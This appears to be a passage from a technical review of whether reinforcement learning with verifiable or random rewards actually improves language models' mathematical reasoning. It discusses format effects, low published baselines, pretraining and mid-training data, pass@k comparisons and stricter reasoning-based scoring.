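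The figure also does not hold for every model. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with a different recipe, the format share was 2.1 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from −18.5 to 19.9. That base model already put its answer in a box nearly every time it was asked to. Before running this test, Lyu had committed to limiting the claim to models of seven billion parameters or fewer if the share came out below 40 per cent. Lyu generated new outputs rather than repeating the developers' evaluations, so the study does not show how much of any published gain comes from format.

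### Low baselines in published papers

In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) audited seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including the random-reward and one-problem papers and three on rewarding a model's own confidence. They compared the scores these papers reported for their starting models with Qwen's official figures or with a standardised evaluation by Hochlehnert and colleagues.

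In most of the papers, the starting score was well below the reference score. In several, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model does when evaluated properly. The audit suggests several causes: unsuitable prompts, poor answer extraction, the wrong sampling temperature, and limits that cut responses short. Chandak and colleagues conclude that ordinary changes to prompts and settings could have produced much of the gains these papers achieved by training.

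Some of the auditors' comparisons are uneven, because Qwen's official scores come from prompts with worked examples, while many of the papers' scores come from prompts without any. The auditors accept that this is not entirely fair, but argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat adding a few examples to the prompt, which requires no training. The standardised evaluation uses no examples, so this objection does not apply to it. Lyu cites Hochlehnert and colleagues' more general warning that small choices in how a benchmark is run can change results a great deal, and that formatting alone can create false gains.

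Finding a fair prompt is also hard, because a prompt that gives a good baseline on one benchmark can give a bad one on another. In the one-problem study, the four worked examples that Qwen supplies raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score from 51.0 to 59.2 per cent but lowered its AMC score from 35.3 to 20.9 per cent. The sail problem, with a solution written by the model itself, raised both scores.

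### Which gains survive

The score without a template, 72.2 per cent, allows a rough recalculation of the gains that Shao and colleagues found for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500.

| Reward | Score after training (%) | Gain over default prompt | Gain over no template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified answer | 78.5 | +29.1 | +6.3 |
| Majority vote | 76.5 | +27.1 | +4.3 |
| Wrong label | 73.5 | +24.1 | +1.3 |
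| Random | 70.8 | +21.4 | −1.4 |

The gain from random rewards disappears, and so does almost all of the gain from wrong labels. The format-reward run finishes nine points below the new baseline. Only the verified and majority-vote rewards still beat that baseline, and the majority-vote gain is not much larger than the test noise.

The same happens with the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 67.6 per cent without a template. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, it started at 41.6 per cent and improved with all six training signals, but three of them left it below 60 per cent. Reinforcement learning with those three signals raised its score less than removing the template would have.

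This recalculation is biased against training in one respect, because it uses the trained models' scores with the default prompt, and some of those models might also do better without it. The baseline also comes from another team, whose software and length limits may differ. A proper comparison would test each model with its own best prompt.

Answer format and prompt wording explain less of the gain on harder questions. In the one-problem study, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on all 1,209 problems with correct rewards raised its AIME 2024 score from 12.1 to 25.8 per cent. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that the untrained model averages 18.3 per cent without a template, which leaves 7.5 points of the 13.7-point gain. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B also keeps a clear gain on MATH-500. It scored 72.8 per cent after training on the sail problem, compared with 60.4 per cent using the forced Python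 opening, the best prompt found for it in these studies.

The low-baseline explanation accounts well for Qwen's gains from random and wrong-label rewards, but only partly for its gains from correct ones. It does not explain why other models fail to benefit. OLMo2-7B started at 9.0 per cent, which left plenty of room for improvement, yet the format reward did not help it. Better formatting raises a score only if the model can already solve the problems.

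Learning to finish and box an answer counts as elicitation if the model sometimes did so before training. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B already boxed about 60 per cent of its MATH-500 answers, so raising that to 97 per cent elicited a latent behaviour. The improvement is also useful, because a response that repeats itself until it reaches the length limit doesn't help the person who asked the question.

Reinforcement learning can bring out a reasoning behaviour that a model already has, or it can get the model to put its answer letter in a box instead of in the text. Both are elicitation, and neither shows that the model has become better at mathematics. The change in format improves only the score, because a human reader would have understood the answer either way. Studies that report both changes as "reasoning gains" overstate how much reinforcement learning teaches the model.

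### Controls for studies of reinforcement learning

A study can separate these effects if it includes a few comparisons, most of them cheap.

- The baseline should be the untrained model with its best prompt. Researchers should try several prompts, including no template and a worked example, and choose among them on problems outside the test. They should then do the same for the trained model.
- A second run should reward format alone, with the same problems and number of updates. In the one-problem study this comparison reduced a 36.8-point gain on MATH-500 to 7.4 points that depended on the answer being right.
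- A third run should use random rewards. Any gain it produces cannot come from information in the answers, and it may reveal side effects of the algorithm that a format reward would miss.
- Each setting needs several random seeds, with the average reported as well as the best run. Random rewards raised the same model's score in some runs and lowered it in others, so a single curve is weak evidence.
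- The models should come from several families, as Shao and colleagues also advise, because Qwen2.5 starts with an unusual amount of ability that a default prompt conceals.

Researchers should also publish the models' full responses, as Chandak and colleagues ask. Anyone could then regrade them with a different extractor on an ordinary computer, without further training.

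## Tracing behaviours to the training data

Alibaba has not disclosed the synthetic mathematics and code in Qwen's pretraining data, so researchers cannot determine from experiments on Qwen alone where its tendency to write Python came from. To get around this, they either pretrain small models on data mixtures they have chosen or apply the same reinforcement learning to checkpoints saved throughout a single model's training.

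### Pretraining on code and words

*Echo Chamber* took the first approach, with models of 150 million and 1 billion parameters. Nearly all its training mixtures combined mathematical web pages and code with varying amounts of three sets of worked problems.

| Dataset | Problems (millions) | Style of solution | Model that wrote the solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 12.3 | Code | GPT-3.5 |
| OpenMathInstruct1 | 1.8 | Code | Mixtral-8x7B |
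| OpenMathInstruct2 | 14 | Words | Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct |

Each set has its own tags and layout, so a program can identify which set a response imitates. After pretraining, the researchers trained the models on GSM8K questions with an ordinary reward for correct answers, mostly using PPO.

The 150-million-parameter model, pretrained on all three sets, wrote in a mixture of styles at first. It switched to the TinyGSM style within one pass through the questions, and its accuracy rose fastest over the same period. GRPO had the same effect but was less stable, with brief collapses in accuracy.

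Reinforcement learning sometimes moved the model to a style it had used less often. After pretraining on TinyGSM and four copies of OpenMathInstruct1, the small model wrote 62 per cent of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28 per cent in the TinyGSM style, but reinforcement learning moved it to the TinyGSM style. With eight copies, the starting shares were similar and the TinyGSM solutions were more accurate, but the model converged on the OpenMathInstruct1 style and its accuracy fell.

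Model size also affected which style of solution a model converged on. The billion-parameter model, pretrained on the same three sets as the small one, converged on solutions in words, even though these had been its rarest style and less accurate than its TinyGSM solutions. It still finished with a higher score than the small model. The researchers suggest that larger models are better at solving problems in words, while small ones rely on simple code.

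If the accuracy of each style stayed fixed, a reward for correct answers would always favour the more accurate style. The larger model's switch makes sense if its solutions in words improved faster during training. This does not explain the result for the mixture with eight copies, where accuracy fell as the model converged.

Shao and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning steers each Qwen model towards the strategy that already works better for it. *Echo Chamber* usually found the same, but changing the pretraining mixture or the model size could reverse the result. Even a full list of Qwen's training data might therefore not be enough to predict which strategy reinforcement learning would strengthen.

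All these runs used accurate rewards, so they do not show which style random rewards would amplify. If the clipping explanation is right, it should be the most common one. Repeating the four-copy run with random rewards would test this well, because accurate rewards favoured the less common style in that run.

### What the model loses and what it refines

Converging on one style improved single attempts and raised the accuracy of a majority vote over 64 responses by about 5 per cent, but pass@64 declined towards the end of training. A model that stops writing solutions in words can presumably no longer solve some problems that it could solve only that way. With a KL penalty ten times as strong, the model kept writing some solutions in words. Its pass@1 was about the same and its pass@64 stayed stable, so most of the loss of variety was not necessary for the gain.

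Reinforcement learning also changed details within a style. A small model pretrained on TinyGSM alone had only one format available, but reinforcement learning still improved its accuracy and made its responses more typical of TinyGSM. Even the quotation marks around the description at the top of each program became consistent, although the reward did not depend on punctuation.

Adding more copies of TinyGSM to the pretraining data raised both the score after reinforcement learning and the gain from it.

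The improvement extended beyond the training questions to the harder problems of MATH-500. The billion-parameter model pretrained on all three sets rose from 33.4 to 43.8 per cent on that test, and the one pretrained with TinyGSM as its only set of worked problems rose from 4.8 to 9.6 per cent. The OpenMathInstruct sets contain problems generated from MATH's training questions, so reinforcement learning on school arithmetic raised scores most where pretraining had already covered problems similar to those in the test.

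### How much exposure is enough

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, generated all their training data. Their program builds a chain of arithmetic operations and turns it into a story problem, such as one about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. They can change the kind of story and the arithmetic, including the length of the chain, independently. They pretrained models of 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of these problems. To exclude lucky guesses, they counted a response as correct only if every step and the answer matched the correct solution.

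In one experiment, the pretraining data included problems with 2 to 20 operations in one setting, but only two-operation problems in a second. Reinforcement learning then used problems of every length from both settings equally. When the second setting made up 0 or 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data, the model did not transfer its skill to that setting. At 1 per cent, reinforcement learning worked even on 20-operation problems, and pass@128 in the second setting rose by up to 60 per cent.

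The model needed only enough short problems in the second setting to learn that setting's vocabulary, and did not need to see long ones there. But 1 per cent of 10 billion tokens is 100 million tokens, a lot of text about one kind of story. The threshold is specific to this set-up and is weak evidence of how common a behaviour must be in a commercial model's training data.

A second experiment varied the difficulty of the reinforcement learning problems after pretraining on chains of 2 to 10 operations. On chains of that length, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. Training on chains of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve, also raised pass@128 by up to 42 per cent on chains of 15 to 20, which the base model could almost never solve. Zhang and colleagues conclude that studies disagree about whether reinforcement learning extends a model's abilities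 partly because they use problems of different difficulty relative to pretraining.

They also tried mid-training, which applies the pretraining objective to a narrower set of problems similar to those in the reinforcement learning stage. For the same total computation, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning did 10.8 per cent better on the hardest problems than reinforcement learning alone.

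### Mid-training a Llama model

Mid-training can also change how a full-sized model responds. In *OctoThinker* (2025), a Llama model trained by reinforcement learning tended to give its final answer too early and then repeat itself. The researchers continued its pretraining for 200 billion tokens on a high-quality data mixture, then made three versions by finishing the training with short worked solutions, long ones, or both.

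They report that this made Llama a suitable base model for reinforcement learning, and that more mid-training led to better results. However, long solutions made the reinforcement learning less stable.

Changing the data was enough to change how Llama responded to the same kind of training, as it was when Gandhi and colleagues primed Llama for Countdown with a few million tokens. Llama's architecture was therefore not the obstacle. But 200 billion tokens can teach a lot of mathematics as well as habits for working through problems, so the experiment does not show whether Llama had lacked the mathematics or the habits.

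### One model at 37 points in its training

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) followed one model, OLMo-2 7B, through its training. They took 25 checkpoints from pretraining on 3.9 trillion tokens of mostly web text, and 12 from the later mid-training on a curated mixture.

Each checkpoint went through reinforcement learning twelve times, four with correct rewards and eight with rewards decided by a fair coin toss. Each run lasted 500 steps with four rollouts per step, which makes 2,000 responses per run, about as many as Shao and colleagues drew in two steps. The training problems came from a generator of arithmetic word problems, and another 200 problems served as the test. In a typical problem, Victor buys three pages at $8 each and pays $84, and the model must calculate his change. The model is unlikely to have memorised the answers to generated problems,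 although it may have learned this type of problem well.

Three checkpoints illustrate the pattern that the researchers describe.

| Checkpoint | Score before (%) | Mean gain, correct rewards | Mean gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 billion tokens of pretraining | 0.5 | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| End of pretraining | 2.5 | +79.5 | +4.3 |
| 5 billion tokens of mid-training | 13.5 | +85.9 | +26.8 |

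Mao and colleagues call the first checkpoint "dormant", because neither correct nor random rewards improve it. The second is "receptive", because it improves with correct rewards. The third is "autodidactic", or self-taught, because it also improves with random rewards. Four of its eight runs with random rewards ended between 59.0 and 77.5 per cent, and the other four between 2.5 and 17.5 per cent.

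The change from dormant to receptive is well supported. The model scored 3.5 per cent after both 462 billion and 839 billion tokens of pretraining. Training with correct rewards then raised the earlier checkpoint to an average of 5.3 per cent and the later one to 31.1 per cent. The extra pretraining had prepared the model to learn arithmetic without raising its initial test score.

The researchers call this property reachability, meaning how far a model can improve from its current state under fixed limits on the training. For a checkpoint θ₀ and a training budget *B*, they define it as

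$$\text{Reach}_B(\theta_0) = \sup_{\mathcal{A}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[J(\mathcal{A}_B(\theta_0))\big]$$

Here 𝒜 is any training procedure within the limits, *J* is the test score of the model it produces, and the expectation averages over the randomness of training. The supremum is the best average score across these procedures. Random-reward training is one of them, so its average score is a lower bound on reachability without correctness feedback.

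### Why the coin reveals nothing about the answers

To use random rewards in this way, the researchers must exclude the possibility that the rewards teach the task. They prove that

$$I(R_t; C_t \mid H_t, X_t) = 0$$

where *R* is the reward for a response at step *t*, *C* is whether the response is correct, *X* is the problem and *H* is the history of the run. The mutual information *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. It is zero here because the coin ignores the response.

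A second result is that nothing in the whole training run depends on which answers are right. Suppose two runs use the same checkpoint, problems and random draws, but one has an accurate answer checker and the other has a checker that marks every answer wrong. Both models write the same first rollouts, and the coin gives them the same rewards, so they receive the same update. They start the second step identical, and the same argument applies to every later step, so the final models are identical too.

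A model can still learn from the problems and from its own responses, so the proof does not show that the finished skill existed before training. The proof also takes the training settings as given, though the researchers chose some of them based on accuracy in an exploratory sweep of 1,224 runs.

Nor does the proof say that scores should stay the same on average. The average gradient from random rewards is zero, but its spread can still shift a model's average behaviour. For a smooth measure of behaviour *f* and a small step size η, the researchers give the expected change as approximately

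$$\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\text{tr}\big(\nabla^2 f \; C\big)$$

where *C* is now the covariance of the gradient and ∇²*f* is the curvature of *f*. If *f* curves upwards, steps in opposite directions raise it more than they lower it. Accuracy is not smooth, so this is only a guide, but the same asymmetry is easy to see near the bottom of the scale. A model that starts at 13.5 per cent can lose 13.5 points at most and can gain 86.5.

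### The mean and the best run

Of the twelve mid-training checkpoints, the one taken 5 billion tokens into that stage had the largest average gain. The table below lists all twelve, with mean gains calculated from the published scores of the individual runs.

| Mid-training tokens (billions) | Score before (%) | Mean gain, random rewards | Best of eight runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13.5 | +26.8 | 77.5 |
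| 9 | 19.0 | +3.6 | 78.0 |
| 13 | 19.0 | −11.8 | 20.0 |
| 17 | 19.5 | −8.3 | 28.5 |
| 21 | 26.0 | +13.3 | 89.5 |
| 26 | 23.5 | −8.8 | 32.5 |
| 30 | 15.5 | +1.0 | 51.5 |
| 34 | 14.5 | +9.4 | 40.5 |
| 38 | 21.0 | +1.5 | 82.0 |
| 42 | 11.5 | +20.4 | 81.5 |
| 47 | 18.5 | +3.4 | 67.5 |
| 50 | 20.5 | −6.7 | 23.5 |

Only three checkpoints gained more than 10 points on average, and four lost points. The mean gain over all twelve was 3.7 points, slightly less than the 4.3-point gain at the end of pretraining that the researchers count as a weak response. Random-reward runs from mid-training checkpoints ended 17.3 points higher on average than those from pretraining checkpoints, but they also started about 15 points higher.

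The largest average gains mostly came from checkpoints with low starting scores. The four that began below 16 per cent gained an average of 14.4 points, while the other eight lost 1.7 points. With only eight runs per checkpoint, this pattern is suggestive, but low baselines also made gains look larger in the Qwen experiments.

Mid-training had a clearer effect on how widely the results varied. None of the 200 random runs from pretraining checkpoints ended at 50 per cent or more, but 15 of the 96 from mid-training checkpoints did. Among those 96 runs, 22 gained more than 10 points and about 33 lost more than 10. Another 20 runs reached 50 per cent at some evaluation and then fell back, so further random updates often undid an improvement.

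The study's charts of the three stages plot the best run at each checkpoint, which makes random rewards look much more helpful than they are on average. After 38 billion tokens of mid-training, for example, the best run scored 82.0 per cent, but the average gain was 1.5 points. Picking the best run requires grading all eight on the test questions, so the plotted results depend on information about correctness that the coin toss had kept out of training.

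Mao and colleagues calculate that choosing one of eight runs adds at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information. Three bits are too few to encode how to do arithmetic, so a run that scores 82 per cent suggests that the checkpoint needed only a modest change to solve these problems. But a few bits can change a score a lot. If one run scores 0 and another 80 per cent, a single bit is enough to report 80 instead of the average of 40. The best score also tends to rise with the number of runs, even when training does nothing on average. The claim that a model improves without being told which answers are correct therefore depends on the mean score across runs.

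The same problem affects the results on other tasks. In one, the model had to combine facts about invented people and cities. The best runs with random rewards at the four mid-training checkpoints scored between 35 and 81 per cent, but the average score fell at all four, by 7 to 37 points. Correct rewards raised the score to at least 99 per cent at every checkpoint.

Results from a newer model, OLMo-3 7B, give the self-taught stage better support. Random rewards lowered its arithmetic score early in mid-training, but after 100 billion tokens of mid-training they raised it from 30.0 per cent to an average of 47.7 per cent. SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, became receptive at the last of four checkpoints but never gained much from random rewards.

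### Two learners with the same rollouts

Chen and colleagues attribute gains from random rewards to the accuracy of a model's rollouts. To test whether anything else about the model matters, Mao and colleagues trained two checkpoints on the same responses. One checkpoint came from the end of pretraining and the other from 5 billion tokens into mid-training.

Each checkpoint wrote four responses to each of 500 questions. The researchers then trained both checkpoints on each set of responses, using the same coin tosses and the same initial values for the small set of added parameters that training adjusted. Both runs in a pair therefore rewarded the same wrong answers and withheld rewards from the same correct ones. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each set of responses.

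| Responses written by | Model trained | Score before (%) | Mean gain | Best run (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining checkpoint | Pretraining checkpoint | 2.5 | +0.6 | 9.5 |
| Pretraining checkpoint | Mid-training checkpoint | 13.5 | +4.5 | 80.0 |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Pretraining checkpoint | 2.5 | +2.9 | 14.0 |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Mid-training checkpoint | 13.5 | +13.7 | 57.0 |

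With responses from the mid-training checkpoint, the mid-trained learner gained 10.7 points more than the other learner, with a 95 per cent interval from 3.3 to 19.0. With responses from the pretraining checkpoint, the difference was 3.9 points and the interval included zero. Without the one run that reached 80 per cent, the average gain in the second row would have been 0.4 points instead of 4.5.

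The researchers planned six statistical tests, and only one remained significant after correction for multiple testing. It showed that, given responses from the pretraining checkpoint, the mid-trained learner's score changed more, counting both rises and falls. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the learners differ than that they differ in how often they improve. It does not contradict Chen and colleagues' calculations, which concern models that train on their own fresh responses.

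The training formula for these runs did not include clipping, so the 13.7-point average gain in the last row arose without the mechanism that Shao and colleagues propose. In an earlier set of runs by the same team, clipping was switched on, but no token's probability ever moved far enough to trigger it. One run's score still rose from 16.0 to 85.5 per cent with random rewards.

### Training on random tokens

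If neither the rewards nor the rollouts fully explain the gains, the prompt may contribute. To test this, the researchers trained the last mid-training checkpoint with random tokens in place of each question. One condition kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and finish with the answer on a marked line, while the other replaced the whole prompt with random tokens. They tested every trained model on real arithmetic problems and repeated the experiment with base models from the Qwen and Llama families.

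| Model | Score before (%) | With instruction: mean (range) | Without instruction: mean (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B, 32 runs each | 20.5 | 17.5 (0–68.5) | 20.4 (14.5–23.0) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 8 runs each | 44.3 | 50.8 (0–91.5) | 46.4 (43.0–51.0) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 8 runs each | 25.5 | 16.6 (1.0–64.0) | 19.6 (9.0–31.5) |

A run of OLMo-2 could reach 68.5 per cent after training on prompts that contained the instruction but no problem. The model must have drawn on mathematics it already knew, since neither the prompts nor the rewards supplied any. Without the instruction, its score hardly changed. Training changed the added parameters by about as much in both conditions, so the difference in scores does not simply reflect a lack of parameter change in one model.

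The instruction made large changes more likely in both directions. OLMo-2's score rose or fell by an average of 12.6 points with the instruction and 1.1 without it, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Of the 32 runs with the instruction, only four gained more than 10 points, eight ended at 5 per cent or below, and the mean score fell. The researchers also removed digits and words such as "solve" from the fully random prompts, so the instruction was not the only difference between the two conditions.

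The ordinary arithmetic problems did no better as prompts, with OLMo-2 averaging 14.0 per cent over 32 runs and falling to 5 per cent or below in 15 of them. Questions on unrelated subjects, taken from the knowledge test MMLU and placed after the same instruction, gave the highest average, 23.3 per cent over 16 runs, and one run reached 86.5 per cent. Apparently, a prompt needs to make the model answer as it would a maths problem, and random updates can then make that way of answering better or worse.

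### What the checker read

Part of the change was in how the models presented their answers. The main checker looks first for a number after the requested marker, then for one in an equation or an answer phrase, and finally takes the last number in the response. All 15 random runs that ended at 50 per cent or more scored below 50 per cent under a stricter checker that requires the marked line, and 11 of them scored zero. In six runs, no response contained the marker.

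The starting scores are unreliable for a related reason. Base models often answer a question and then invent another, and the checker may grade a number from the invented question instead. When the researchers ignored everything after a new "Question:", the score at the end of pretraining rose from 2.5 to 41.5 per cent, while the early mid-training checkpoint's score rose only from 13.5 to 14.5 per cent. Much of the 79.5-point gain from correct rewards may therefore have come from learning to stop after the first answer.

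The results of the shared-rollout experiment also change under this rule. Random rewards raised the mid-trained learner's score from 14.5 to about 39 per cent, roughly the pretraining checkpoint's score before any reinforcement learning. They lowered the pretraining checkpoint's score to 28.8 or 21.2 per cent, depending on the source of the responses. The two learners still responded differently to the same material, but the mid-trained one may have been recovering an ability that its new answering habits had hidden. The researchers have not validated the alternative rule, so its scores cannot be treated as correct, but they show how sensitive the results are to the choice of scoring rule.

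OLMo's developers have disclosed that its mid-training mixture included the GSM8K training questions and TinyGSM-MIND, a collection in the same style. The model therefore began to respond strongly to random rewards just after it started training on problems much like those in the test. But the rest of the mixture and the learning-rate schedule changed at the same time. To find out whether the arithmetic problems were responsible, researchers could mid-train the final pretraining checkpoint twice, with and without them, and then train both versions with the same random rewards.

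## Whether correct rewards teach new skills

In Shao and colleagues' experiments, rewards assigned by coin toss gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B almost three-quarters of the MATH-500 gain that correct rewards did. This suggests, but does not prove, that correct rewards also only bring out what the base model could already do.

A benchmark score gives the number of questions a model got right, but not which ones or how, so similar scores don't show that two models have the same skills. Two models that both score 75 per cent on 500 questions can differ on as many as 250 of them. Verified rewards also had distinct effects on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Its use of code rose early and then fell, it kept a clear gain on AIME 2025, and it improved steadily on newly generated arithmetic.

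The effect of random rewards also depends on the training prompts. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards on 100 mathematics problems, and its scores on MATH and AMC rose. When they instead used 10,000 prompts from everyday chatbot conversations, its MATH score barely changed and its AMC score fell. The prompt sets differed in both size and subject, so the comparison does not show which mattered. In a fine-tuned OLMo 3 model, random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts cut accuracy on GSM8K from 86 to about 32 per cent, while scores for general knowledge and instruction-following fell by only two or three points. Random rewards can therefore badly damage a model's performance in the subject it is trained on, which correct rewards would be expected to improve.

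The coin-toss result therefore shows only that much of the gain on one benchmark was possible without information about which answers were correct. To find out what correct rewards add, researchers have to compare the trained model with everything the base model can do.

### Giving the base model more attempts

Yue and colleagues made this comparison using pass@k in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Suppose a test has two problems, and training makes a model much better at the first but unable to solve the second.

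| Model | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | pass@1 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 30% | 2% | 16% | 96% |
| Trained | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model solves almost three times as many problems as the base model when each gets one attempt per problem, but with 128 attempts the base model solves nearly all of them and the trained model solves half.

Yue and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions that other groups had trained with correct rewards. They used values of *k* up to 128 on the larger test sets and 1,024 on the contests. The trained models were ahead at *k* = 1, but the base models overtook them at values in the tens or hundreds. On Minerva Math, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 per cent ahead at *k* = 128. Tests on programming and visual mathematics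 problems showed the same pattern.

On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a range of LiveCodeBench programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model had solved 19 of those. Yue and colleagues conclude from results like these that the base model sets the limit of what a model trained this way can do.

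The right-hand end of such a curve needs care. The researchers drew *n* responses per problem, with *n* equal to the largest *k* they plotted. At that point the usual estimator becomes

$$\text{pass@}n = 1 - \binom{n-c}{n} \Big/ \binom{n}{n} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \ge 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } c = 0 \end{cases}$$

where *c* is the number of correct responses. One success in 1,024 attempts counts the same as 1,024 successes, so on AIME's 30 problems a few rare successes can decide which model is ahead.

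The differences are also small in the team's most closely controlled experiment. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics, and tested it on another 821 and on MATH-500.

| Model | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 (%) | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 (%) | MATH-500, pass@1 (%) | MATH-500, pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
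| GRPO, step 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| GRPO, step 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| GRPO, step 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

At step 150 the trained model solved about seven fewer questions than the base model on Omni-MATH and five more on MATH-500, which is close to a tie. Of the six training algorithms the team compared, three finished slightly above the base model on Omni-MATH at *k* = 256 and three slightly below. The trained model fell behind with further training, and by step 450, after about 29 passes through its 2,000 problems, it solved about 43 fewer test questions than the base model.

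This table also shows why MATH-500 is a poor test for new skills. The base model solved all but 19 of the 500 questions within 256 attempts, so reinforcement learning could make at most 19 questions newly solvable.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to problems that the base model solves only rarely. If it solves a problem once in 100 attempts, only about 8 per cent of groups of eight rollouts contain a success. The other groups provide no training signal for that problem, while updates from easier problems keep changing the model's parameters. When the researchers held the model close to its original behaviour on such problems, it kept the rare solutions. The narrowing therefore looks like a side effect of the training method, and a different method could avoid it.

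Yue and colleagues also examined distillation, in which a model learns by imitating solutions from a stronger one. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 beat the base model at every *k* tested, so pass@k can detect new abilities when a model has them.

The second result is weaker. The test used perplexity to measure how probable the trained model's responses were under the base model, and found that they resembled the responses the base model was most likely to write. But it covered only two problems, and perplexity averages over all the tokens in a response. In a response of 1,000 tokens, one token to which the base model gave a probability of one in a million would raise the perplexity by only about 1.4 per cent. The test could therefore miss a solution that depended on a single very unlikely idea.

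### Right answers from faulty reasoning

Many of a base model's correct AIME answers at large *k* might be lucky, since 1,024 random guesses at a question would include the right answer about 64 per cent of the time.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proposed a stricter measure called CoT-Pass@K, which uses the pass@k formula but counts a response only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct. They applied it to Qwen2.5-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with correct rewards. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found for the same pair, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, even at *k* = 1,024.

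The two teams' disagreement on this pair is therefore about what to count. Wen and colleagues had too many solutions to read themselves, so they used an eight-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to judge each one several times, and checked some of its hardest decisions by hand. Its judgements may still be biased towards the long, explicit style of reasoning it learned from R1, which would raise the trained model's score.

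Yue and colleagues checked solutions by hand and got a different result. Of the AIME 2024 problems that Qwen2.5-7B solved in fewer than 5 per cent of its attempts, they could judge six, and five had at least one valid solution. For the trained version, four out of six did. These samples are tiny and come from a smaller model. Their programming tests are better evidence because they are hard to pass by guessing, and the base models caught up with the trained ones there too. Wen and colleagues cite a contrary result from the AceReason-Nemotron study, in which the trained model kept its lead on a newer version of LiveCodeBench.

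The trained model had a smaller advantage on MATH-500 and AMC under the stricter measure, and none on Minerva Math. Wen and colleagues suggest that the base model could already solve the easier problems or had seen them in training, and that the science problems in Minerva were too different from the mathematics the trained model had learned from.

They also explain how a reward that depends only on the answer can improve the reasoning. Let *p* be the share of rollouts with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning leads to the right answer, and β the chance that faulty reasoning does. In a large group, the average advantages are

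$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{sound}] = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{faulty}] = -\frac{p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If 20 per cent of rollouts are sound, α is 0.9 and β is 0.1, a sound rollout has an average advantage of +1.46 and a faulty one −0.36. Training therefore makes sound reasoning more common whenever it reaches the right answer more often.

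If *p* is zero, training has no sound rollout to reinforce. The theorem therefore describes how training selects among outputs the model already produces. It doesn't show that training creates new kinds of reasoning.

Wen and colleagues saw what looked more like new skills being learned when they reproduced the DAPO training. They labelled a training question hard if the base model had failed all 64 attempts at it, and accuracy on these questions rose during training. But a model that solves a question once in 100 attempts on average has about an even chance of failing 64 times in a row. On AIME 2024, the stricter score improved clearly within the first 20 steps, or 320 parameter updates, which is very fast for learning new mathematics.

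### Training for longer

Most of these training runs were short and used a single subject. NVIDIA's *ProRL* (2025) argues that this is why they found no new abilities, and claims that with longer training a model can solve problems it never solved before. According to Wen and colleagues, the NVIDIA researchers suspect that earlier experiments stopped before real exploration could begin. The researchers detected new patterns of reasoning after training but also acknowledged a loss in pass@k.

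A starting model that fails a problem 256 times in a row could still have a success rate of about 1 per cent on it. If the model solved the problem after training, that would show that a very rare solution had become usable, which matters in practice, but it would not show whether the solution was new.

Yue and colleagues' longer run doesn't refute *ProRL*. Their model lost the ability to solve some problems between steps 150 and 450, but they trained it on the same 2,000 problems 29 times. Training for as long on a broad collection would keep giving the model new problems. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much larger runs could eventually outperform the base model. When they raised the number of rollouts per problem from 8 to 32, pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still scored higher at large *k*.

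### Similar gains without training

If correct rewards mostly make good responses a model can already produce more likely, sampling differently should produce some of the same gains. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling* on base models without changing their parameters.

Their method, power sampling, raises the probability of each complete response to a power α and rescales the results so that they sum to one. With α = 4, a response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. Lowering the temperature also favours likelier text, but it adjusts each token choice separately, without accounting for how likely the possible continuations are.

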